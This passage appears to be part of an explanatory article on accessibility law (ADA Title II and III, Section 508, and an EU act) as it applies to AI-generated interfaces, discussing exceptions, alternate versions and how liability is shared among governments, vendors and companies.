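The rule has an exception that might matter for generated interfaces. A government can fall short of WCAG if it demonstrates that the effect on access is minimal, meaning that disabled people can still do the same things with substantially equivalent timeliness, privacy, independence and ease of use. A slightly pale caption might qualify, but a booking form without a working Confirm button would not, even if only one user in a million received it.

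The rule is also stricter than WCAG about alternate versions. Governments may rely on an alternate version only if technical or legal limitations prevent them from making the original accessible. A city therefore can't routinely give sighted residents a generated form and send blind residents to an older, tested one, but it can give everyone the older form whenever the generated one fails its checks.

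Private businesses open to the public come under Title III and face lawsuits over inaccessible websites. But the Justice Department hasn't set a technical standard for them, and Palamountain (2026) describes the rulemaking to set one as paused indefinitely.

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act applies to federal agencies and the technology they buy, develop or use. Its standards rely on WCAG 2.0 levels A and AA, an older version than the Title II rule uses. According to W3C (2023), Section 508 also applies WCAG to non-web documents and software, so an agency's interface is still covered if A2UI draws it as a native screen instead of a web page. Federal buyers commonly ask vendors for conformance reports, so a vague rating could affect a sale before any user complains.

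### Who answers for a faulty screen?

No regulator or court appears to have ruled specifically on interfaces generated at runtime. The closest official statement is in the April rule from the Justice Department, which says governments have used generative AI to produce a lot of "potentially inaccessible" content that the 2024 rule would cover. Its examples include emails, policy documents and teaching materials, but not working interfaces. The department treats this content as another litigation risk that justifies extra time, not as an exception.

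Under Title II, a government remains responsible for content it provides through contractors or licenses. If a city buys a generated booking system for its sports halls, residents can hold the city to the rule even though a vendor wrote the prompt and another company trained the model. The law firm Reed Smith advises contractors to keep working toward compliance too. Whether the city can recover its costs from the vendor depends on their contract.

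In the EU, the company that offers the service to consumers has the main duty. Both the Act and the Title II rule exclude some third-party content, but those exceptions probably don't cover the output of a model that a company pays for and displays in its own interface. The European exception applies only to content that the company neither funds, develops nor controls. The American one doesn't cover content that third parties post under an arrangement with the government.

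Responsibility within the company can still be unclear. A missing accessible name may come from the model, the prompt, the component, the renderer or a check that someone turned off. Gorla (2026) argues in *Accessibility in the age of AI* that organizations using AI need clear accountability, partly because testers can no longer examine all the code it produces. For a generated interface, someone should have the authority to switch the product to its fallback when a serious fault appears, without waiting for the next audit.

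Responsibility is harder to divide when two companies produce one screen. With A2UI, a restaurant's agent may send the description of a booking form, while a separate assistant app draws it. If a screen reader finds no label on the date input, either the agent didn't send one or the app failed to pass it on. A complete record could show which happened, but not which company was obliged to give the user an accessible form. Contracts between the two should specify who checks the finished screen and who keeps the record.
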